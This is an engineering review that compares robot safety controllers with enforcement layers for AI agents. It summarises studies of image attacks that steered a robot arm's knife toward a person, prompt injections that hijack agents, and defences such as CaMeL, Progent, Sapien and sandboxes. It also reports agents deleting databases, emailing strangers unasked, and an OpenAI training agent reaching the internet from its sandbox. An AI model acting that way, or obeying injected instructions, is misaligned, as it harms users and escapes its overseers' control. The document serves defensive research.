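A model does not keep to safe distances and speeds by itself, and an attacker can make it do worse. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, tested what happens when someone tampers with the camera images. They derived three levels of violation from ISO/TS 15066:

- Critical: a robot with a dangerous tool comes closer to a person than a set distance.
- Dangerous: the tool or a held object moves too fast, or the gripper lets go too early.
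- Risky: the robot touches something it should not.

These rules are much simpler than the specification. They use a fixed critical distance instead of adding up approach, reaction and braking distances, and they don't limit force or pressure.

The researchers built nine simulated scenarios, three for each level, and recorded 2,400 sequences of images and actions. They attacked two fairly small models, ACT and Baku, in 20 test sequences per scenario. In the detailed results, averaged over both models, violations occurred in 72 percent of critical, 52 percent of dangerous and 50 percent of risky sequences. The paper's introduction instead gives 52, 67 and 50 percent. These attacks required full access to the model. When the researchers prepared an attack on a substitute model and used it against ACT, the success rate dropped from 50 to 10 percent.

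They also replayed attacked sequences on a real UR3 arm that was holding a knife and had been told to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved toward them.

*ANNIE* describes no safety controller enforcing limits in these tests, so the results show that a model is not a safeguard, but they do not show that the limits fail. A safety plane between the arm and the person would have worked whatever the images showed, because it relies on joint sensors rather than cameras. Speed and force limits would have helped much less against a blade. A risk assessment for one known gripper also does not cover a model-steered arm that may pick up any tool it finds. The simplest remedy is to keep blades out of the arm's reach.

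### Harm within every limit

Some hazards depend on what an object is and where it goes, not on how the arm moves. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes that require nearly the same movement, but only one scene in each pair is dangerous. In one pair, the robot hands a baby a toy or a knife. In another, it pushes an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. They trained four models on only the harmless versions, then tested them on ten pairs.

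As the models got better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. In the pair that involved pouring liquid near electronics, a model called π0 succeeded at neither version early in training, but later completed the harmless version 24 percent of the time and the hazardous one 18 percent. The same pattern appeared on a real robot arm. A limit on speed, force or position cannot block only the hazardous version, because the movement is practically the same in both.

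Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. They added a second model that judged the scene about every 20 steps and could hold the arm still, but it had its own blind spots. They also trained the models on examples of refusing, but these models relied on superficial cues and failed when the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded alike.

Unsafe behaviour in ordinary tasks can also go unnoticed, because most benchmarks record only whether the robot finished. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks. A run counted as unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeded 200 newtons, the robot moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres, or a held object tilted by more than 15 degrees or slipped by 2 centimetres. Fifteen models succeeded in more than 90 percent of the tabletop tasks, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs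 were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. Among five kitchen models tested together, the more successful ones were not much safer. Success ranged from 43 to 82 percent, while the share of safe runs stayed near 50 percent.

These percentages are not injury rates, because the scenes contained no people, the simulator calculates brief impacts imprecisely, and pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres aside is usually harmless. They still show what a safety controller would miss. The controller can limit joint torque, and it could keep a cup upright by limiting tool orientation if the cup sits straight in the gripper. But the motor sensors do not directly measure whether a part is sliding out of the gripper or whether the arm has pushed something off the bench. Training can reduce such errors. When Fan and colleagues trained one model to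 prefer safe successes over unsafe ones, its share of safe runs on one set of tasks rose from 85 to 91 percent, averaged over three training runs, which left about 9 percent unsafe.

### Filters between the model and the arm

If the model's commands often exceed a limit, the safety controller keeps stopping the arm and little work gets done. Several research groups have therefore put a software filter between the model and the arm to correct these commands before they trigger a stop.

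*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that can slow or stop the arm but never takes it off the path the model has chosen. Before each short step, the filter calculates everywhere the person and the arm could be by the time the arm has braked. If they could touch, the filter brakes the arm, unless the task allows contact and the arm's kinetic energy is low enough. The braking rule is based on speed and separation monitoring in ISO/TS 15066, and the exception for low-energy contact is based on force limiting in the same document.

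They tested the filter on a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some of them away, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face. Near the face, the filter limited kinetic energy to 0.001 joules, which is about 26 millimetres per second for an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms. Each combination of model and task ran 30 times with the filter and 30 times without. The arm was in violation 56 percent of the time on average without the filter and never with it. Task success was 79 percent without the filter and 80 percent with it.

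In the sorting task, the robot succeeded 80 percent of the time with the braking filter, which kept the arm on its path, but only 43 percent of the time with a filter based on a control barrier function, which steered the arm away from the person. The detours took the arm to positions that the training examples did not cover, and the model often could not recover. The researchers had also left speed out of the model's inputs, so that slowing the arm would not produce inputs unlike those in the training examples.

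Braking cannot help when a fixed obstacle blocks the path, because the arm would wait forever. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) instead allowed detours and changed the training examples. They placed an obstacle in the arm's way in two tasks, putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and ran each version 20 times. The table shows their results for the model π0.5.

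| Training examples | Filter | Runs without collision, both tasks | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths | No | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Direct paths | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, no obstacle in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Paths around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision but made the original model almost useless. When retrained on the same number of more varied examples, the model could continue after a detour. A second model, GR00T N1.5, performed better than the original with the filter and no retraining. Its success rate rose from 35 to 40 percent in the sponge task but fell from 70 to 40 percent in the drawer task. The retrained π0.5 models still needed the filter. Without it, they avoided collisions in at most 80 percent of runs in the sponge task, and in at most half when the obstacles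 were unfamiliar.

This filter protected only the tool. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to the whole arm and whatever it was holding. In 1,600 simulated runs, the share of runs without a collision rose from 23 percent for the unfiltered model to 91 percent. It was only 77 percent when the filter ignored the held object, which poses the same problem as the long rod that reaches through a safety plane. Overall task success rose from 49 to 56 percent, but in one group of tasks it fell from 50 to 39 percent. Some failures occurred because the model kept reaching for an object the filter kept the arm from touching.

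In a demonstration, this filter kept a real arm away from a person and a ball that repeatedly entered the workspace, while the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks. The demonstration did not measure reliability. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors to follow or for the arm to avoid.

None of these studies reports a performance level for its filter, so a factory would still need the certified limits as well as the filter, as with ABB's planning aid. The filters also depend on cameras. *Intervention-Robust VLA* uses a neural network to find the obstacle. *VLPSA* uses one to find the object the arm should pick up, and its filter then removes that object from its map of obstacles. If the network mistook a hand for the object, the filter would stop protecting the hand.

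### Neural networks inside the safety function

The safety limits can still work when a learned model chooses a wrong movement. But if the safety controller uses a learned model to locate people, that model is part of the safety function, and its errors can disable the protection.

Bricher and Müller (2025) compared four networks for this purpose in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*. A depth camera monitored a worker and a KUKA iiwa arm while the arm tightened three screws at an engine block. When the worker came too close, the arm slowed from as much as 1.6 metres per second to a speed that met the contact limits, for example 100 millimetres per second near a hand. The table lists the longest delay from detection to reduced speed, how far a worker walks in that time, the largest allowance for position error in any direction, and the average time for the whole job.

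| What the network finds | Longest delay | Worker's travel | Position allowance | Job time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.77 m | 24.8 s |
| The person's outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.42 m | 25.6 s |
| The person's joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| The area of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |

The job took 27.0 seconds with a conventional laser scanner, so the best networks saved about 15 percent of the time. The slowest network did as well as the fastest, partly because it located body parts more accurately. But this was a feasibility study with one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller state that their system is not certified.

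Its figures show why such a system is difficult to rate. The position allowance is the average error plus one standard deviation, which about one reading in six would exceed if the errors were normally distributed. The longest delay was recorded during five minutes of measurement, and a longer one may occur in use. The network that draws a box around the person did not detect the person in certain poses.

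The PFH does not capture this last kind of error, because the error is not random. A network that overlooks a crouching worker will probably do so every time someone crouches that way, and a second channel with the same network would overlook the same worker. The failure also looks like normal operation, because the network gives the same output for an overlooked person as for an empty cell.

Testing alone cannot close the gap either. Hartmann and colleagues add that, for most robots, the 2025 edition specifies SIL 2, the IEC's corresponding grade, alongside PL d. Bricher and Müller's position measurements lasted three minutes each, but to show with 95 percent confidence that a network stays below PL d's limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, testers would have to run it for about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss.

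In their system, the command to slow down passed through a safety-rated control unit to safety-rated inputs on the robot. These parts reliably pass on the network's output, including its mistakes. A sensor that works on a different principle is a better check, which is why Parma and colleagues paired their camera with radar. A more cautious design would keep a certified scanner in charge and use the network only to lower the speed further. A mistake by the network would then waste time without reducing safety, but the design would give up most of the 15 percent, which came from allowing higher speeds than the scanner did.

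### What European law requires of learned safety components

The Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in its strictest category. The category also includes learning systems built into a machine if they perform a safety function. For this category, the manufacturer must involve an independent conformity assessment body, even if it follows a harmonised standard. A VLA model that only chooses movements is not in this category, as long as separate equipment performs the safety functions.

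The term "self-evolving" clearly fits a network that keeps learning in the factory. It fits less well if the network stops learning before delivery, as with the people detectors described above. A manufacturer who assumes the term excludes such networks takes a legal risk, and the technical difficulties are the same under either reading.

Another requirement is that control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy must not cause the machine to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the movement space with planes and joint limits. No safety function in ISO 10218 enforces the defined task, so a manufacturer would need other evidence that the model keeps to it.

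Standards offer only limited help so far. In 2024, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety. It sorts AI techniques into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures to be covered, and those that the standards cannot cover. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and the IEC then began work on a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

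### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The filter by Römer and colleagues brakes the arm to a standstill if it cannot confirm that the next movement is safe, and the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes an emergency stop if it finds no safe command. Both filters rely on a stopped robot being safe. That may not be true of a humanoid that balances on two legs, because it falls over if a stop cuts the power to its motors.

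If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms fell like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, and the fall would release about 500 joules. In the collision model for the arm at the bench, a person's chest can absorb only 1.57 joules before the force exceeds the limit. A speed limit on the motors would not limit the energy of the fall, because it comes from gravity. The robot could fall after a safety stop that worked as intended and hit anyone within 1.7 metres.

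IEEE (2025), the engineering association, notes in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. Some factories already use humanoids, but BSI, the British standards body, explains that no existing standard fully covers them. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial settings.

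ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs or wheels, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover their integration. By June 2026, the first part had reached consultation on a committee draft, a fairly early stage. Novanta, a component maker in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard may appear around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version, on which work began in January 2026.

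According to the draft's published scope, these robots could become unstable without power, but the scope does not specify a safe state. The robot could stand still with its motors on, much like a monitored standstill, or kneel or sit down in a controlled way before cutting the power. Both options need working motors, sensors, computers and a charged battery until the robot is down, whereas an arm with spring-closed brakes needs none of these to stay in place.

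If the two channels of an arm's safety controller disagree, the controller can stop the arm without finding out which one is wrong. A humanoid has to keep balancing after the disagreement, so it needs a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or a simple backup that can lower the robot to the ground. If a learned model does the balancing, that model becomes part of the safety function and is as hard to rate as a network that detects people.

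## Limits enforced outside the model in software agents

A software agent acts on the outside world almost entirely through tool calls. To make one, the model names a tool, such as one for sending money, and fills in details such as the recipient and the amount. Ordinary software then carries out the call, so an enforcement layer can check each call before it takes effect.

One reason to check is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the whole inbox. The model receives this text along with the user's request and may obey both. Agents also cause damage without an attacker. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, report that agents have emptied users' inboxes and deleted production databases. One web-browsing agent could not find what it was looking for, so it collected a site owner's contact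 details and sent unsolicited emails.

### The reference monitor and Simplex

The principle of checking every action is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but a malicious user could write a program that took control of the operating system and read everything on the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. It compares each attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

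- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson uses a Honeywell computer to show how a system can fail all three requirements. The computer's hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory. But the operating system, which programs called to read or write files, mostly ran with this check switched off, so some accesses bypassed it. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have helped, because it and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it.

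A reference monitor can only permit or refuse an action, but a machine that needs continuous control, such as an aircraft, still needs a command after a refusal. In the Simplex architecture, a second, simpler controller supplies that command. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex as a way to install new control software in a running factory without risking the plant. The new software runs the plant while it stays within set bounds, and a trusted controller takes over if the plant leaves them. In a version with three computers that monitor each other, a faulty computer loses control within two measurement intervals.

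*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal flight controller is complex, while its backup uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle, because otherwise the backup might take over too late to recover. The normal controller must also be unable to corrupt or delay the backup.

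A robot's safety controller works like Simplex, except that it stops the robot instead of switching to a second controller. Most enforcement layers for software agents are closer to a reference monitor, since they refuse a call and send the agent an error message.

Two "open agency" proposals, both outlines rather than working systems, apply a similar separation to much more capable AI. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler suggests that some models draft plans, others criticise them, people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan within a limited task and budget. David Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) calls for formally checking the AI's behaviour against a detailed model of the world.

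### Prompts, second models and code

A company may want its agent never to pay a new supplier without approval. The simplest way is to write this rule in the prompt, the instructions the model receives. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and recommends it only for guiding the model, because nothing stops the payment if the model doesn't follow the rule. A rule in a prompt is like the speed written in a robot's task program, which limits the arm only as long as the program is correct.

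The company could also have a second model judge each payment. A model can apply rules that are hard to write as code, such as requiring an email to summarise a document faithfully. But it can misjudge, and the text it reads may contain a prompt injection aimed at it. The check also takes time, and airline simulations described in *NOMOS* (2026) took 74 percent longer on average when a second model read the whole conversation before every action that would change a record. A second model resembles a neural network that detects people for a robot's safety function, because its mistakes are failures of the protection.

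The third way is to have ordinary code or the operating system enforce the rule, for example by comparing the supplier's account number with a list. *NOMOS* turns written company policies into such code, and each check takes microseconds. The code accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get a payment through by stating that the user approved it.

Only this third way resembles a safety controller, which measures the arm's speed instead of relying on the speed the program commanded. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) argues that such a check protects equally well no matter how easily an attacker can manipulate the model, unlike a guardrail, which tries to make the model resist or filter out attacks.

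### Rules for single actions

The simplest enforcement layers check one action at a time. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might apply whenever the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the agent has to ask the user first.

AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, and checks its rules before each action, after each result and at the end of the task. A rule can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action or tell the model to reconsider. The last response is much weaker than the others because it leaves the decision to the model that just broke the rule.

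Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run programs for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333, or 79 percent. In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the code did not contain the flaw the agent had been told to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91 percent, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90 percent. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs by hand and let 58 through as harmless, so about one warning in six was unnecessary.

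With a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, but the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 59 to 54 percent. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds.

AgentSpec allows anything that no rule prohibits, so whoever writes the rules has to anticipate each danger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks any call that no rule allows. It sits between the agent and its tools, so developers need not change the agent's internal design. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. It might permit Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it. After blocking a call, Progent can end the run, ask the user or return an explanation to the agent. The tests used the last option, which lets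 the agent carry on with the user's task.

Blocking by default requires different rules for each task, and nobody can write them by hand for every request. Progent therefore has a model write the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have altered. But some tasks need permissions that can't be identified from the request alone. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, and the list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, the agent then needs permission to read those emails and use Slack. An attacker could use an injection in one of those emails to request more permissions in the same way.

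Progent separates the two kinds of change with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. A manipulated model can therefore propose a dangerous permission but can't grant it. In the tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

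Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the data. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. These results are for a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. With careful human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. The first set of rules, left unchanged, reduced the share to 2.5 percent.

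The AgentDojo results exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel. Progent could not have stopped them, because booking a hotel was the task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does not prevent attacks on the agent's text, such as a false statement in its answer to the user. The paper also warns that an injection may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the person approving the update notices the change.

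### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to keep a prompt injection from reaching the model that decides what to do. It uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The second reads untrusted text, for example to extract a date from an email, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

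The interpreter also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The labels are necessary because an injection could still change a value, such as the address the program sends a document to. A rule can use the labels to block an email whose recipient isn't allowed to read the contents. An attacker can also influence which branch of the program runs, but can't add a step that the first model did not write.

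Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. They asked a group of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, which contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent did not act on the instruction, but included a summary of the result in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

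The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The coordinator can tell the third agent to send "the provided content" to Julie, but it has to pass the content itself through the data channel, which the planning model can't see. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setting.

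| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Using CaMeL in each agent removed nearly all the attacks, and every remaining attack crossed from one agent to another in the way described. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no rules in these tests about who may read which data, so the results come only from separating the plan from the data.

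The separation makes ordinary work harder because the first model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than 1 point for the two strongest. Developers also have to describe the format of each tool's results in advance so that the model can write a program to process them.

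### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A planted injection tests the model and the enforcement layer together. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test did not measure what CaMeL would stop if a better attack fooled the model. Robot integrators have the same problem when they test a speed limit with a program that never exceeds it.

Tiffany and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested Sapien, an enforcement layer whose rules can depend on what the agent has already done. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the rules permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

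Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the one for sending money, which would let the agent send any amount to anyone. A rule written in advance can't name the recipient, because the agent must check the account to identify them. Sapien's rule can require the agent to list the transactions first, and permit a payment only to a sender on that list and only in the amount received.

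In Sapien, as in Progent, a model writes the rules from the user's request, and ordinary code enforces them. Sapien sits in the software that passes the model's calls to its tools. When it blocks a call, it reports which condition failed so that the agent can try a permitted alternative. A rule may include a yes-or-no question for a second model, such as whether an email matches the document it summarises. The second model can only add restrictions, so even if an injection makes it answer wrongly, the recipient and the order of steps remain fixed.

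If the user delegates part of the request to a web page, Sapien leaves a gap in the rules and fills it after the agent has fetched that page. This is stricter than allowing every tool from then on. But anyone who can edit the page can influence the rules, just as they could have openly written a harmful task on it.

On AgentDojo, Sapien's rules ruled out 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them, while a list of permitted tools ruled out 83 to 87 percent. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks and more than 600 tools. In the full test, Sapien ruled out 65 percent of 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32 percent.

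The attacks on Toolathlon were harder to rule out because they used the same tools as the task. In one, the agent was supposed to summarize interview feedback, and the attack changed a candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in the summary. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* likewise concludes that most of what gets past a sound check is manipulation within the rules. A robot poses a similar hazard when it hands over a knife instead of a toy with nearly the same movement.

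Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. With it, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without any rules. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks with four models, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without rules.

### Mistakes in the rules

Sapien often kept an agent from finishing a task because the model that wrote the rules had no access to the data, and the rules rested on wrong assumptions about the data or the steps required. A rule might require the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, while the database lists the hotel as "London Luxury". The check then works as designed but blocks a legitimate call. Other rules left out a tool that the agent needed for reading, or had a second model check a condition based on too literal an interpretation of the request.

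Rules can also let harmful actions through. Wang and colleagues had a model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87 percent of the risky code in new cases, but some recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the household robot, the model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

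*NOMOS* warns that a layer without judgement "will execute these defects exactly as written", much as a safety controller enforces a speed limit mistyped with an extra zero. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules as thoroughly as other software. Its suggestions include scenarios written by independent authors and mutation tests, in which testers deliberately introduce an error into a rule to check whether the test suite detects it.

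A good rule can also help the agent finish its work. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), short pieces of code checked each proposed call against the database and blocked changes that broke the rules. This improved the success rate as well as safety, because some of these changes would have corrupted the records without an error message and made the task impossible to complete. According to *NOMOS*, the system's four checks were written by hand, and people would have to maintain them as the rules changed.

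### Sandboxes and approvals

A rule about a tool call restricts very little if the tool is a command line, because a single call can run any program. AgentSpec's rules can search the code for a delete command, but that search would miss many other ways to delete a file. For the Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues removed the general Python tool from all agents and required Sapien's rules to specify the permitted terminal commands.

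A sandbox moves the check into the operating system. It might let the agent's programs write only to one project folder and connect only to listed servers. If a program tries to delete a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks the deletion, however the agent wrote the program. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands in such sandboxes. They also have permission settings that determine which actions need the user's approval.

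A sandbox comes closest of all these layers to meeting Anderson's requirement that every attempt go through the monitor. It does not meet his requirement that the monitor be small enough to test completely, because the core of the modern operating system that enforces it has millions of lines of code. A sandbox also allows good and bad changes alike inside the project folder, so the agent can still delete everything there.

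The user may be able to judge such changes, but only if the agent doesn't ask too often. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* considers the risk that reviewers get tired and that attackers send many requests in the hope that one gets through. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in 100. An attacker who can make 500 requests will get about five approved. If code permits only ten requests per task, the expected number of wrong approvals falls to 0.1. The paper proposes such a limit, in the form of a fixed approval budget, and concludes that human review helps only when it supplements a check by code.

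### Leaving room for a late stop

All the layers described so far can block a call before it takes effect. But some limits apply to a total, and the system that tracks the total may record a payment only after it goes through, so the halt can come after the total has passed the limit.

In an invented example, an agent can make up to 20 payments a minute of up to €50 each, and a halt takes three minutes to act. The amount that can leave the account after the trigger is

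20 payments per minute × €50 × 3 minutes = €3,000

If the company wants to lose no more than €10,000, it has to trigger the halt at €7,000, just as a robot has to start braking before it reaches its boundary. If the monitoring system reads the total only once a minute, another €1,000 may leave before the next reading, so the trigger has to be at €6,000. Sha and colleagues define this safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operation and damage. Their guaranteed maximum time for a takeover is useful because calculating the margin requires knowing the longest possible delay.

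The company can reduce the €3,000 by lowering either the payment rate or the delay. At five payments a minute, the agent can pay out only €750 in the three minutes. At the original rate, a halt that acts within 30 seconds reduces the amount to €500. If ten such agents share the account, they can pay out €30,000 in three minutes, so no trigger could keep the loss below €10,000.

The calculation is valid only if code enforces both the €50 limit and the limit of 20 payments a minute. If 20 is only the agent's usual pace, an attacker who controls the agent could make it pay faster. The halt must also cancel queued payments, which stopping the model alone would not do.

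If the payment service itself keeps the total, it can refuse any payment that would exceed €10,000, and the company needs no margin. The service has to count each payment as soon as it approves it. Otherwise, two payments of €50 could arrive together when the total is €9,950, and the service would approve both.

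## Where the robot pattern fits software agents and where it does not

The payment limit is easy to enforce because money is easy to count, one service makes every payment, and a refused payment leaves the account unchanged. Speed and force limits on a robot arm have similar advantages, but much of an agent's other work lacks at least one of them. The robot limits depend on six conditions:

- Harm follows a quantity that a sensor can measure.
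- The system has a safe state.
- Every action passes one checkpoint.
- The planner does not search for gaps in the limits.
- Actions that are harmless one by one stay harmless together.
- The limits rest on measurements, and the equipment that enforces them has a stated failure rate.

### Harm that follows a measurable quantity

A robot's safety controller needs no information about the purpose of a movement, because a force of 140 newtons on a trapped hand hurts just as much when the arm is delivering a gear housing as when its program has gone wrong. An agent's actions rarely have a comparable measure of harm. A forty-word email can confirm a meeting or reveal a planned corporate takeover, and the same delete command can remove temporary files or a company's only backup.

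Limits on spending, data volume, number of recipients and rate of action are the closest software equivalents to a robot's speed and force limits. Spending limits work best, because most of the harm is the money lost. Data volume limits work less well, since a limit of one megabyte would block a holiday photo and let a password through. A limit on recipients doesn't prevent false messages, but a company can correct a false message to ten customers more easily than one to ten thousand. A rate limit gives people time to notice a problem, much as the limit of 250 millimetres per second in manual mode gives a robot's operator time to step away.

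*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* gives a reason to doubt that any fixed set of quantities is enough. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in simulated quadcopter flight and in customer-management software. The agents learned from both teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to reproduce on new tasks. They attribute this to the link between a task and its safe execution being more complex than the link between a task and its execution alone.

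This result concerns what an agent learns, but an outside limit doesn't have to be learned or describe safety completely. An arm's force limit doesn't account for blades, so the integrator keeps blades out of the arm's reach and uses the limit for other hazards. A company can likewise keep its only backup out of an agent's reach and cap the agent's spending and number of recipients. Someone has to make these choices for each installation, and the work grows with the range of tasks. The same problem arises with robots, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that the notion of safety must become more nuanced the more a robot can do.

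### A safe state

Cutting motor power and closing the brakes makes a robot arm safe after almost any fault, though it doesn't make a balancing robot safe. Halting a software agent, however, can do damage. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's million customer records to a new database layout and is halted after 600,000. If the shop's software can read only the old layout, those 600,000 customers can't log in until someone finishes or reverses the move.

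The arm's safe state also has to be designed, since an arm without brakes would drop when it lost power. A database transaction provides a similar safe state by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do. If the agent moves the records in one transaction, a halt partway through leaves the old layout intact. But a transaction can't recall an email or a payment to another company. The designer can put such steps last, or split the job into stages that each end in a usable state and let the agent finish the current stage before it halts. Finishing the stage resembles a category 1 stop, in which the arm brakes along its path before the power goes off, and the time it takes is the agent's equivalent of stopping distance.

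Few designs specify well when an agent should stop, defer or hand over to a person. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating agents, identifies this as a recurring gap, especially when these behaviours have to hold up under vague goals, incomplete information and attack. The survey classifies 61 papers on safety: 23 on functional safety, 29 on attacks and 9 on both.

A safeguard must also stop the system soon after it detects a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from its sandbox. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand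 about two and a half hours after the alert. With that delay between detection and stop, a robot's safeguard would be useless, however good its sensors were.

In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central stop for its research systems, also called Control Room, which it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the steps. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and refuses the request if it may not. The delay comes from a cache of earlier permissions, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests by default, just as a cut wire in a robot's emergency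 stop circuit stops the arm.

In 35 seconds, the agent from the payment example could make about 12 payments, worth at most €600 in total. Spending that much before the agent stops is tolerable, but refusing further output does not by itself end a program the agent has already started on another computer.

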